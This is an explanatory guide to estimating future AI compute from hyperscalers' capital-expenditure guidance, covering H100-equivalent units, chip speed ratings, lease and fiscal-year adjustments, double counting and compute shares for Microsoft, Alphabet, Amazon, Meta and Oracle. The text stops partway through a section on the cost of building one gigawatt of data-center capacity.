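# Converting hyperscaler capital expenditure guidance into projected AI compute

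## The calculation in outline and the units it uses

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as land, buildings and computers. Listed companies report it every quarter, and many also give investors guidance, a public statement of how much they expect to spend over a coming period. At hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centers, much of this money now goes on accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A forecaster who knows what a hyperscaler plans to spend, and roughly what accelerators cost, can therefore estimate how much computing power the company is about to buy.

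The forecaster has to estimate how much capex goes to AI chips because the companies seldom disclose it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, counts five hyperscalers: Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. All five publish their capex, but none breaks out how much is for AI, let alone for chips. In a rare disclosure, Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs that year, but it never confirmed whether it did.

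Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their spending plans are therefore a fair guide to how fast the total will grow, though a sum over the five misses more than a quarter of it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 guidance of four of them, all but Oracle, at $720–740 billion. Forecasters can also start from chip sellers' revenue or from the electric power that data centers draw. Guidance has a clear advantage over reported revenue because it covers money not yet spent.

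### The core formula

For one company and one year, the calculation is:

new H100e = capex × compute share ÷ price per H100e

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, used as a common unit for chips of very different speeds. The compute share is the fraction of capex spent on AI servers and the network linking them, as opposed to land, buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers or (in Amazon's case) warehouses. The price per H100e is the spending on AI servers and their network divided by the number of H100e bought.

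If a hypothetical company guides to $100 billion of capex for next year and 60% of it buys AI servers and their network, the company spends $60 billion on AI hardware. At $20,000 per H100e, that buys $60 billion ÷ $20,000 = 3 million H100e. To get a projection for the industry, the forecaster does this calculation separately for each company and adds up the results, because the share of capex spent on AI hardware and the price per H100e differ a good deal between companies.

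The result is the amount of new hardware bought in a year. The company's total stock is that amount plus the hardware it already owned, minus what it retired. Some of the new chips will not yet be installed when the year ends.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, made a projection of this kind in April 2025. Dean took each company's announced spending for the year, assumed a share for AI servers somewhat above the previous year's, and set the resulting dollars against a number of H100e:

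| Company | Announced spending, 2025 | Share to AI servers | Spending on AI servers | Projected new H100e | Spending per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | 70% | $56 billion | 2.4 million | $23,000 |
| Google | $75 billion | 58% | $44 billion | 2.2 million | $20,000 |
| Amazon | $100 billion | 48% | $48 billion | 2.2 million | $22,000 |
| Meta | $65 billion | 54% | $35 billion | 1.6 million | $22,000 |

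The four rows add up to $183 billion and 8.4 million H100e. Only the first column, announced capex, comes from the companies. The shares are Dean's judgment, informed by an outside firm's estimates of what each company spent on AI servers in 2024, and the chip counts are also estimates. Epoch AI puts 2025 capex at about $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, so the announcements Dean used were too low for both companies.

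Dividing one year's formula by the previous year's gives a version in growth rates, which is handy when the levels are uncertain:

growth in new H100e = growth in capex × growth in compute share × growth in computing power per dollar

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shortens the calculation by leaving out the middle term. AI spending was growing about 70% a year and chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so new compute would grow about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI gives a wider range of 2 to 3 times, which is reasonable because newly installed compute grew 2.7 times in 2025, when hyperscaler capex also rose about 70%. The shortened calculation cannot show whether the gap between 2.2 and 2.7 arose because AI took a larger share of capex, a dollar bought more compute than the historical trend implied, or companies other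 than the hyperscalers increased their buying faster.

### Matching the price to the spending

The formula works only if the spending in the numerator and the price in the denominator cover the same equipment. They are easy to mismatch because prices reported in the press are often for a bare chip, while estimates of corporate spending usually cover whole servers.

An accelerator needs a server with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and networking, so a forecaster who divides spending on AI servers by the price of a bare chip will overestimate the number of chips. Epoch AI cites a May 2023 breakdown by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, in which eight H100s cost $195,000 and the complete server cost about $270,000. Dividing $270,000 by the bare-chip price of about $24,400 gives about eleven H100s, but the server holds only eight.

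That is a 38% overstatement, which would raise the invented company's total from 3 million H100e to 4.1 million. The gap persists with newer hardware. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 systems cost roughly $40,000–50,000 per GPU, compared with $30,000–40,000 for the equivalent B200 chip sold alone.

The opposite mistake is to divide an estimate of spending on chips alone by the price of a full server, which gives too few chips. A forecaster can also divide all spending on AI data centers, including buildings, by a cost per H100e that includes buildings. Any of these approaches works as long as the spending and the cost cover the same things, so a forecaster has to check what a published price covers before using it. For example, Epoch AI's data on chip performance per dollar use the price of the accelerator card or module without the server, so they suit comparisons between chips, but the prices need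 a markup before they can be used in the formula above.

### Chip speeds and how sellers quote them

Adding up different accelerators requires a measure of speed, and the usual one is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number is a computer's form of scientific notation, in which some of the bits hold the digits and others hold the exponent. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one operation. AI chips perform hundreds or thousands of trillions of these a second. (A trillion FLOP/s is a teraFLOP/s, and a thousand trillion is a petaFLOP/s.)

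A chip's rated speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible bit patterns, an 8-bit format has 256, and a 4-bit format has 16. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic coarser but requires less storage and computation. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving toward lower-precision formats. Halving the number of bits generally doubles the rated speed. For example, the H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones.

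Those are dense ratings, meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's chips also have a mode for sparse arithmetic. If two of every four neighboring values in a model's weights are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero, and its rated speed doubles. Nvidia's headline figures assume this pattern. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, a SemiAnalysis report on that year's Nvidia conference, remark that no one uses it and treat the dense figure as the real one. The same H100 therefore has at least these four speeds, in trillions of operations a second:

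| Number format | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

Nvidia's product page gives only the sparse speeds for these formats, marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a guide for users of the university's computing cluster, gives the same numbers and adds that the speeds without sparsity are half as high. The figure of 1,979 is especially easy to misread without a label because it is both the sparse 16-bit speed and the dense 8-bit speed. The figure of 989 on Nvidia's page is the sparse speed for a different format, TF32, not the dense 16-bit speed. The table above is for the SXM version of the H100, and the PCIe card version runs at about three-quarters of that speed.

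The choice of rating matters little if it is the same for every chip, but mixing ratings distorts the comparison. Epoch AI rates a GB200 GPU at 2.53 times an H100, comparing their dense 8-bit speeds. Dividing the GB200's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed would double the ratio to about five. Mixing number formats has a similar effect. At the 2025 conference, Nvidia gave its future Rubin chip a dense 4-bit speed of 50,000 trillion operations a second. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed would make a Rubin worth 25 H100s, but at least half of that figure would come from the change in format.

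A chip count can refer to dies or packages. A die is one piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component that goes onto a circuit board. An H100 package has one main computing die, but a standard package of the later Blackwell generation has two, and Nvidia has not always counted GPUs the same way. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped. Epoch AI reads this as 6 million dies, or 3 million packages. On that reading, at 2.53 H100e per package, the shipments come to about 7.6 million H100e. Treating the 6 million as packages would give about 15 million. Nvidia announced in March 2025 that it would count dies from Rubin onward, so a rack with 72 packages would be called NVL144. For the formula, it is safest to work out the number of packages first and then use the price and speed of a package.

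### H100-equivalents and what they leave out

*AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so each one counts as about two-thirds of an H100e. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit formats because it believes they are now common both in training at the major labs and in inference (running a finished model).

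Dividing the price of a chip by the same ratio gives its price per H100e. If a GPU in a GB200 rack costs $45,000, the middle of the range given earlier, then the rack costs $45,000 ÷ 2.53, or about $17,800, per H100e. This excludes the cost of the network that links racks together.

Dean instead defines the unit as total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. For the H100 this is 1,979 × 8 or 989 × 16, both about 15,800. The two definitions agree for most chips, because their speed doubles whenever the number of bits halves. They can differ when a designer favors one format. Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed of its B300 chip more than 50% above the B200's, partly by devoting chip area to 4-bit and 6-bit circuits. A measure based on 4-bit speed reflects that whole gain, while an 8-bit measure reflects only the increase, if any, in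 8-bit speed.

A more serious limitation is that H100e measures only arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory adds around $4,000 to its price. Both chips count as one H100e, so a company that switches from the H100 to the H200 pays more for the same measured compute.

Memory matters most in inference. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to move the language model's weights from its memory to its arithmetic units, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI therefore considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Dean uses memory bandwidth instead of processing performance to estimate how many copies of an AI model a company could run. No fixed correction works for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps. *Heterogeneous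 Computing* (2026) finds that the amount of memory and bandwidth they need per operation varies substantially with the task and the model.

Epoch AI estimated in a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A forecast that used H100e as a stand-in for the number of agents the world's chips could run would have underestimated that growth by a factor of nearly 1.8. The same shortcut would probably have worked much better for a question about training runs.

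H100e is also a measure of rated speed, and chips in use run well below their ratings. They wait for data from memory or from other chips, and software written for one design may run poorly on another. Dean assumes that 40% of the rated speed goes into the arithmetic a model requires. The invented company's 3 million H100e, which have a combined 8-bit rating of 5.9 × 10²¹ operations a second, would then deliver about 2.4 × 10²¹. If every chip achieved the same 40%, this correction would not affect comparisons between companies. But the percentage probably differs between, say, a mature Nvidia cluster and the first large deployment of a new custom chip, and H100e counts both at their full rated speed.

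## Reading the guidance and putting companies on the same basis

Hyperscalers hold a call with investors after each quarter, and most capex guidance comes from those calls. Fitzgerald has collected the 2026 guidance of four of them as it stood after the calls for January, July and October (in billions of dollars):

| Month | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
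| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | over 640 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

All the figures, including Microsoft's, are for calendar 2026, although Microsoft's financial year ends in June. The companies' own statements match the table. Meta's results release (Meta, 2026) gave the July range, and a Chinese news brief, Yicai's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026), reports the October one. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same October figures as the table for Microsoft and Amazon.

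The January total is the least reliable number in the table because Microsoft's part of it is an outsider's estimate. The other three companies are a safer basis for measuring the year's revisions. Their combined guidance rose from $490–520 billion in January to $550–570 billion in October, or about 11% at the midpoints.

Oracle is not in the table because its guidance covers a fiscal year that ends in May. We can estimate a rough figure for it using a total from FactSet (2026), a financial data company. In July, FactSet put the calendar-2026 guidance of all five companies at close to $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments. The midpoints for the other four then came to about $710 billion, if Amazon's plan was still January's $200 billion. Subtracting that leaves roughly $90 billion for Oracle and the prepayments. This estimate is crude because a 2% error in the total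 would change Oracle's part by $16 billion. Adding the $90 billion to the October figures for the other four gives somewhat over $800 billion for all five.

### Why the 2026 figures moved

A company can change its guidance without changing how many chips it will buy. Microsoft is the clearest example because it explained each step.

In April, Microsoft (2026) expected to spend roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, and attributed about $25 billion of that to higher component prices. The same equipment would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices. A forecaster who divides $190 billion by the old price per H100e will therefore overcount the chips Microsoft is buying.

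In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered the figure to about $175 billion without changing its investment plans. The figure fell because Microsoft now assumes that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future data center leases will be classified as operating leases rather than finance leases. Its capex includes finance leases but not operating leases. US accounting rules treat a lease as a finance lease, in effect a purchase on credit, if it passes any of several tests. One test is whether the lease runs for most of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one.

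The October cut to $170 billion reflected a real delay. Microsoft said that some capacity due from other companies was late and that it now expected delivery in the first half of 2027.

Between April and October, the guidance fell by $20 billion, or 10.5%. Of that, $15 billion was a change in the accounting for buildings, which has no effect on chips. The other $5 billion, about 3% of the July figure, moved from 2026 into 2027. Putting the April and October figures into the formula with the same compute share and price would therefore wrongly cut the projected number of chips by 10.5%.

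According to FactSet, Alphabet raised its guidance to $180–190 billion in the spring, before the larger rise in July, and Meta raised its guidance to $125–145 billion. FactSet links the high total for 2026 to component prices, especially memory chip prices. Some of the extra spending at these two companies probably buys no extra computing power either, though there is no figure for them comparable to Microsoft's $25 billion.

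Companies can also miss their guidance late in the year. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it must spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance, up from $51 billion in the third. Meta had spent $86 billion and must spend another $49–59 billion, up from $35 billion. Even the bottom of Meta's range is about 40% more than it spent in the third quarter. A few late deliveries could push some of this spending into 2027, as happened at Microsoft.

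### What the companies have said about 2027

None of the four gave a dollar figure for calendar 2027 in October. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Yicai reports that Meta declined to give a specific outlook but expects to keep investing heavily. Oracle's guidance for fiscal 2027 covers the first five months of calendar 2027.

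Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than the midpoint of their 2026 guidance. The estimates that FactSet compiled in July are much lower, with all five companies spending more than $900 billion by fiscal 2028. Part of the gap exists because those estimates count only cash spending. They also predate the increases that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta made later that month, and FactSet notes that such estimates have repeatedly been revised upward. Fitzgerald's number seems closer to the companies' recent statements, but it is one analyst's guess and should not be treated as guidance in a projection.

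One reason for caution about 2027 is that the companies can no longer pay for this growth out of their own cash flow, so their plans depend more on lenders and shareholders than earlier plans did. Epoch AI finds that the five companies' cash capex has been growing about 70% a year and their cash from operations about 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta did spend more on capex that quarter than their operations brought in. FactSet calculates that new debt rose from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026.

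### Fiscal years

The easiest adjustment is to make every figure cover the same twelve months. Microsoft's quarters line up with calendar quarters, so its calendar-year spending is the sum of four reported quarters. It spent $31.9 billion, $41.0 billion and $45.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and expects to spend over $50 billion in the fourth. The total is a little over $168 billion, which agrees with the guidance of about $170 billion.

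Microsoft's fiscal 2027 runs from July 2026 to June 2027. Its first two quarters come to $45.2 billion and over $50 billion. Microsoft expects spending to accelerate, so it seems safe to assume that neither of the last two quarters will fall below $50 billion, which would bring the fiscal year to more than $195 billion. Using the fiscal 2027 figure for calendar 2026 would overstate that year's spending by at least $25 billion.

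Oracle is harder to align because its quarters end in August, November, February and May. Epoch AI assigns each quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most, so September–November, for example, counts as October–December. Oracle's calendar 2026 is therefore the second half of its fiscal 2026 plus the first half of its fiscal 2027.

If Oracle's spending grows through its fiscal year, the second half accounts for more of the annual guidance than the first. At 70% annual growth, spending in each half-year is √1.7, or about 1.30, times that of the half-year before. The first half then gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1.30), or about 43%, of the year's total. On a hypothetical fiscal-year budget of $80 billion, the first half gets about $35 billion, compared with $40 billion under an even split.

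### Cash spending and finance leases

Companies also differ in what they call capex. The narrowest measure is the cash paid for property and equipment. Broader ones add finance leases, and they do so in different ways. Microsoft reports both measures, so the size of the difference is visible (in billions of dollars):

| Quarter of 2026 | Capex as Microsoft states it | New finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment |
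|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 31.9 | 4.7 | 30.9 |
| April–June | 41.0 | 5.6 | 35.8 |
| July–September | 45.2 | 7.4 | 39.4 |
| Total | 118.1 | 17.7 | 106.1 |

Microsoft's stated capex was 11% higher than its cash spending over these nine months. The last two columns do not add up to the first, because equipment often arrives in one quarter and Microsoft pays for it in another.

Meta's guidance includes finance leases too, but only the principal it repays on them. Microsoft records the full value of a lease when the lease starts. If each company took a $1.5 billion building on a 15-year finance lease, Microsoft's capex would rise by $1.5 billion at once, while Meta's would rise by an average of $100 million a year. In the first year, the lease would add about fifteen times as much to Microsoft's capex as to Meta's.

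Amazon's capex guidance covers cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald's tally of its capex includes finance leases. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion for the four companies in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the other three companies' spending leaves about $179 billion for Amazon. If Amazon's total for the year matched its guidance of $220 billion, only $41 billion would remain for the fourth quarter, about half of the third quarter's $78.7 billion. Amazon gave no hint of such a drop, so some of the discrepancy must come from comparing a total that includes leases with a cash forecast, although Amazon may also be on course to exceed its guidance.

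The choice of basis changes the five companies' combined capex estimate by more than $100 billion. FactSet expected over $690 billion of cash capex across their respective 2026 fiscal years, and close to $800 billion on the calendar-year basis that includes leases and prepayments. Either number could appear in a headline as hyperscaler capex for 2026.

### Amazon's warehouses

Because Amazon's capex includes warehouses, what matters for computing is the part that goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. In the third quarter of 2026 this was $51.1 billion of $78.7 billion, or 65%. (Fitzgerald's text gives the share as over 73%, which does not match those two figures.)

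AWS's share of Amazon's capex varies a good deal from quarter to quarter. The growth rates that Fitzgerald reports imply that it was about 79% in the second quarter and about 70% in the third quarter of the previous year. Applying 65% to the full-year guidance gives AWS $143 billion, and applying 79% gives it $174 billion. The two quarters combined give 71%, or about $156 billion, a more sensible figure to carry forward than either extreme. The $156 billion still includes spending on AWS's buildings and ordinary servers.

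### Building that stays out of capex

A hyperscaler can add computing capacity without recording much capex. The effect on a projection depends on what it rents.

If a company rents an empty data center on an operating lease and fills it with its own servers, its capex includes the servers but not the building. The chip estimate will still be right if the forecaster uses a higher compute share to account for the missing building. Suppose 60% of Microsoft's original $190 billion, or $114 billion, was going to AI hardware. After the July restatement, Microsoft would still spend $114 billion on AI hardware, but out of $175 billion, so the share would be 65%. A forecaster who kept the old 60% would get $105 billion and miss about 8% of the chips.

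If a hyperscaler rents servers that are already running, as it would from a smaller cloud company, its capex may not include the chips or the building. Meta (2025) said it would meet its computing needs both by building and by contracting with outside cloud providers, so its capex understates the computing power it can use. Capex may still be a good guide to the computing power Meta owns, and a forecaster has to decide whether to project what Meta owns or what it can use.

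FactSet puts the five companies' lease-related commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets at about $820 billion, mostly for data centers. Leasing affects Oracle's figures the most. Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years, starting between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029, that total almost three times its capex guidance for fiscal 2027. Its capex will therefore include less spending on buildings than its expansion suggests, so dividing that capex by a cost per H100e that includes buildings would underestimate its chip count.

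Joint ventures can also keep construction spending out of a company's capex. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will invest 20% of that cost, or $8.2 billion, and then lease the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Other investors supply the remaining $32.8 billion, which does not appear in Meta's capex during construction. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's own $8.2 billion will appear there. Any servers Meta buys for the sites would still be in its capex, so the chip count can be right even though capex leaves out most of the construction cost.

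Purchase commitments can mislead in the other direction because they are promises to buy things later. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of them, more than four times its capex for the year. Adding them to capex would count the same equipment twice, once now and once when Alphabet pays for it. Some of the money will never be capex, because the agreements also cover energy and inventory. Alphabet now sells TPU systems to other companies, and the systems it holds for sale are inventory. The commitments are still evidence that Alphabet is serious about its guidance for 2027, but they do not give a capex figure for that year.

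### A consistent series from company filings

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission instead of relying on their own definitions of capital expenditure. Listed companies attach standard machine-readable tags to the numbers in these filings, so Epoch AI can find the same item for every company. For each quarter, it adds the cash paid for property and equipment to the value of new finance leases. Amazon reports its cash spending under a slightly different tag, so Epoch AI makes an exception for it. Oracle's quarters are mapped as described above.

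When Epoch AI compares spending with incoming cash, it uses only cash capex, because a company pays little when it signs a finance lease. Cash capex plus finance leases is better for estimating added capacity, because a company can use a leased building just as it uses one it has bought.

Filings cover only the past, so guidance has to be converted to the same basis. One way is to compare a company's stated capex with the rebuilt series over recent quarters and assume that the ratio will hold. For Microsoft, the first nine months of 2026 give $118.1 billion as stated, $106.1 billion in cash, and $123.8 billion for cash plus new finance leases. Scaling the calendar-year guidance by those ratios gives three figures for the same year:

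| Basis | Microsoft's calendar-2026 capex |
|---|---|
| Cash only | about $153 billion |
| As Microsoft states it | about $170 billion |
| Cash plus new finance leases | about $178 billion |

The ratio of stated capex to cash is not stable, because one large lease can change it for a quarter and Microsoft's new policy on building lives will reduce the number of finance leases. In the January–March quarter, stated capex was 3% above cash, compared with about 15% in each of the next two quarters. A usable ratio requires several quarters of data, and a forecaster should recalculate it after an accounting change.

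On this consistent basis, Epoch AI found that the five companies' capex had grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend held. Company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth at the time, but guidance has since risen. The four companies in the first table now guide to a combined $720–740 billion, and adding any plausible figure for Oracle brings the total to about the trend or above it. Extrapolating the trend would have been a better forecast for 2026 than using January's guidance, although higher component prices account for some of the difference.

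### Double counting

Public announcements about AI spending overlap heavily. Two kinds of overlap are especially common.

The first mistake is to add a cloud customer's commitment to the capex of the company that owns the servers. Say an AI developer signs a contract to rent $50 billion of computing over five years, and the cloud company spends $30 billion on servers to fulfill it. Adding the two announcements gives $80 billion, but only $30 billion of servers are bought. The contract price is also a poor measure of hardware, because it covers electricity, staff, buildings and the cloud company's profit as well. At the end of September, Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come, including commitments from OpenAI. Microsoft will buy the hardware for those contracts out of its own capex, so the contracts add nothing to a projection that already includes that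 capex.

Two companies' capex can also overlap. Microsoft said that its capex for July–September was lower than planned because outside capacity arrived late, and it mentioned delays to GPU leases and GPU rental contracts. This implies that it treats at least some of the rented GPUs as finance leases and includes their full value in its capex. The cloud company that owns those GPUs will have included them in its own capex when it bought them. A world total should count them once. A forecaster should remove them from Microsoft's figure to count chips by owner, or from the owner's figure to count chips by user.

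The second error is to add a chip buyer's capex to the chip seller's revenue. If Meta buys $10 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips, the same chips are included in both Meta's capex and Nvidia's revenue. The same goes for Broadcom's revenue from the TPUs that Google installs in its own data centers. Buyers' spending and sellers' revenue are two ways to estimate the same quantity, so it makes sense to compare them, but adding them counts the same chips twice.

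### Buyers outside the five

The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Epoch AI says it does not include every owner, so the true share may be lower if the missing owners are mostly small.

The simplest way to get a world total is to divide the five companies' figure by 0.71. But 71% is their share of all the chips in existence, while guidance is about new chips. Because the share was rising, the five must have received more than 71% of what was added. Ignoring retired chips, if the world's total grew k times between the two dates, their share of the additions was:

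(0.71k − 0.63) ÷ (k − 1)

If the total quadrupled, for instance, this is about 74%. Suppose a forecaster projects that the five will buy 20 million H100e in a year. Dividing by 0.71 gives a world total of 28.2 million, and dividing by 0.74 gives 27.0 million. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the share will keep rising.

Hyperscaler guidance may miss some AI compute, because AI developers have begun to acquire hardware with money from outside investors, which doesn't appear in any hyperscaler's budget. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPUs, has promised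 to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Other investors lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic, with Google backing the rent.

Google's and Broadcom's promises are guarantees, so they add nothing to either company's capex unless something goes wrong. A world total should therefore include the TPU systems as a separate item, and count them only once, because the debt, Anthropic's lease payments and the sellers' revenue all relate to the same racks. The item also has to be spread over time, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

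At $34.5 billion, this first deal equals about 5% of the four companies' 2026 guidance. Broadcom and its financial partners, Apollo and Blackstone, present it as the start of a program to support more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost somewhat under $690 billion, nearly as much as the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Much of that capacity may never be built, but if even a third of it is, a world total estimated by scaling up the five hyperscalers' guidance using their 2025 share is likely to be too low.

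## Estimating the share of capex that buys AI hardware

Once a forecaster knows what a company's capex covers, the next step in the formula is to estimate the compute share, the fraction of capex that buys AI hardware. Several hyperscalers publish similar-looking shares that cover a wider category than AI hardware, and most errors at this step come from confusing the two.

This table uses Alphabet's third quarter of 2026 to estimate how much capex goes to chips. Alphabet's capex was $51.4 billion, "the vast majority" of it for technical infrastructure, the company's term for chips, data centers and networking equipment. About 65% of the technical infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment. The other steps in the table need assumptions. The last step uses a cost breakdown by the broker Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

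| Layer | Share of the layer above | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total capex | | $51.4 billion |
| Technical infrastructure | 95% (assumed) | $48.8 billion |
| Servers and network | 65% (from Alphabet) | $31.7 billion |
| AI servers and their network | 80% (assumed) | $25.4 billion |
| Accelerators alone | 67% (Bernstein's proportions for Nvidia racks) | $17.0 billion |

On these assumptions, the compute share is $25.4 billion ÷ $51.4 billion, or 49%. Counting 65% of all Alphabet's capex as AI hardware would give $33.4 billion, which is 32% too high.

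Analysts do confuse these layers. In a July note, S&P Global (2026) gave Alphabet's full-year guidance of $195–205 billion, then wrote that around 60% of planned spending would go to servers. But Alphabet's split applies only to technical infrastructure. Applying it to total capex causes an error of only a few percent at Alphabet, where technical infrastructure is nearly all of capex, but the same mistake would be serious at Amazon, which also spends on warehouses.

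A reported spending figure can also cover more than the chips it is quoted with. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. That is $100,000 per GPU, though a GPU in a GB200 rack typically cost less than $50,000 including networking. Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may include a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Using $100,000 as the hardware price per GPU would give at most half the right number of chips for a given budget.

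Forecasters estimate the compute share of capex from company disclosures, the cost of building a complete data center, and Nvidia's sales. Each approach has a different weakness, so it helps to try all three before choosing a number.

### What the companies disclose

**Alphabet** discloses its capex split most regularly, but it has changed the categories. In late 2025, according to Converge Digest, about 60% went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking. S&P Global reported the same split in July 2026. In October the split was 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centers. Because the larger category now includes networking, its rise from 60% to 65% does not by itself show a shift toward hardware. Bernstein puts networking at about 13% of the cost of an AI data center. If Alphabet's figure is close to that, the share going to servers alone has fallen.

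Alphabet's capex excludes the TPU systems it holds for sale. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet links the third-quarter increase to TPU sales, so a forecaster counting the chips that Google owns can ignore that increase.

**Microsoft** divides its capex into short-lived assets, mostly computing equipment, and long-lived ones, mostly data centers. The short-lived share has risen quickly:

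| Quarter | Capex | Short-lived share | Short-lived | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41.0 billion | about two-thirds | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three-quarters | $34 billion | $11 billion |

The 2025 figures come from Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company, and CIO Dive gives the same share. The second row comes from Microsoft's July call and the third from *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026).

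The latest increase is probably an accounting effect. The July change in lease accounting took about $15 billion out of Microsoft's capex for the second half of 2026. If half of that fell in July–September, capex on the old basis would have been about $52.7 billion, and $34 billion would have been 64% of it, about the same share as in the previous quarter. The earlier move from half to two-thirds happened before the accounting change, so it reflects a real shift toward equipment.

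Microsoft's short-lived assets include more than AI hardware, so three-quarters is an upper limit on its compute share. The 2025 figure included replacements for worn-out servers and network gear. In July, Microsoft said the spending was mainly on CPUs and GPUs, because customers increasingly build products that use both AI and ordinary infrastructure. By October, the category also reflected higher prices for memory and storage. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) confirms the three-quarters share but gives memory chips as the example of what it buys, which could mislead a reader who saw only that summary.

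**Oracle** says that the "vast majority" of its capex is for revenue-generating equipment. It leases its land, buildings and power, and starts paying for them only when the finished data center is handed over. Oracle's share should therefore be the highest of the five. But it also has database and ordinary cloud computing customers, and it has told investors that AI is not the only source of its cloud growth.

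**Amazon** does not split AWS's capex by type of asset, but it says that customers who spend more on AI also use more of AWS's older services, such as storage and ordinary computing. AWS must therefore be buying many ordinary servers as well as AI servers.

**Meta** seems to give no split between equipment and buildings at all. For Meta, a forecaster has to rely on the other two approaches.

### What a gigawatt costs

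Analysts often describe an AI data center by the electric power it can draw, and several have estimated the cost of building one gigawatt of capacity. These estimates separate hardware from construction, so they give the share of the cost that goes to computing hardware at a site used only for AI.

The totals differ by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion, but Epoch AI now uses $38 billion. Bernstein estimates about $35 billion. Benzinga's *Nvidia's 'Jensen Math' Of $50 Billion Revenue Per GW* (2025) compares a figure from the bank Barclays with one from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) describes the Goldman Sachs model that provides the most useful 2026 estimate. The model's assumptions imply a cost for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell.

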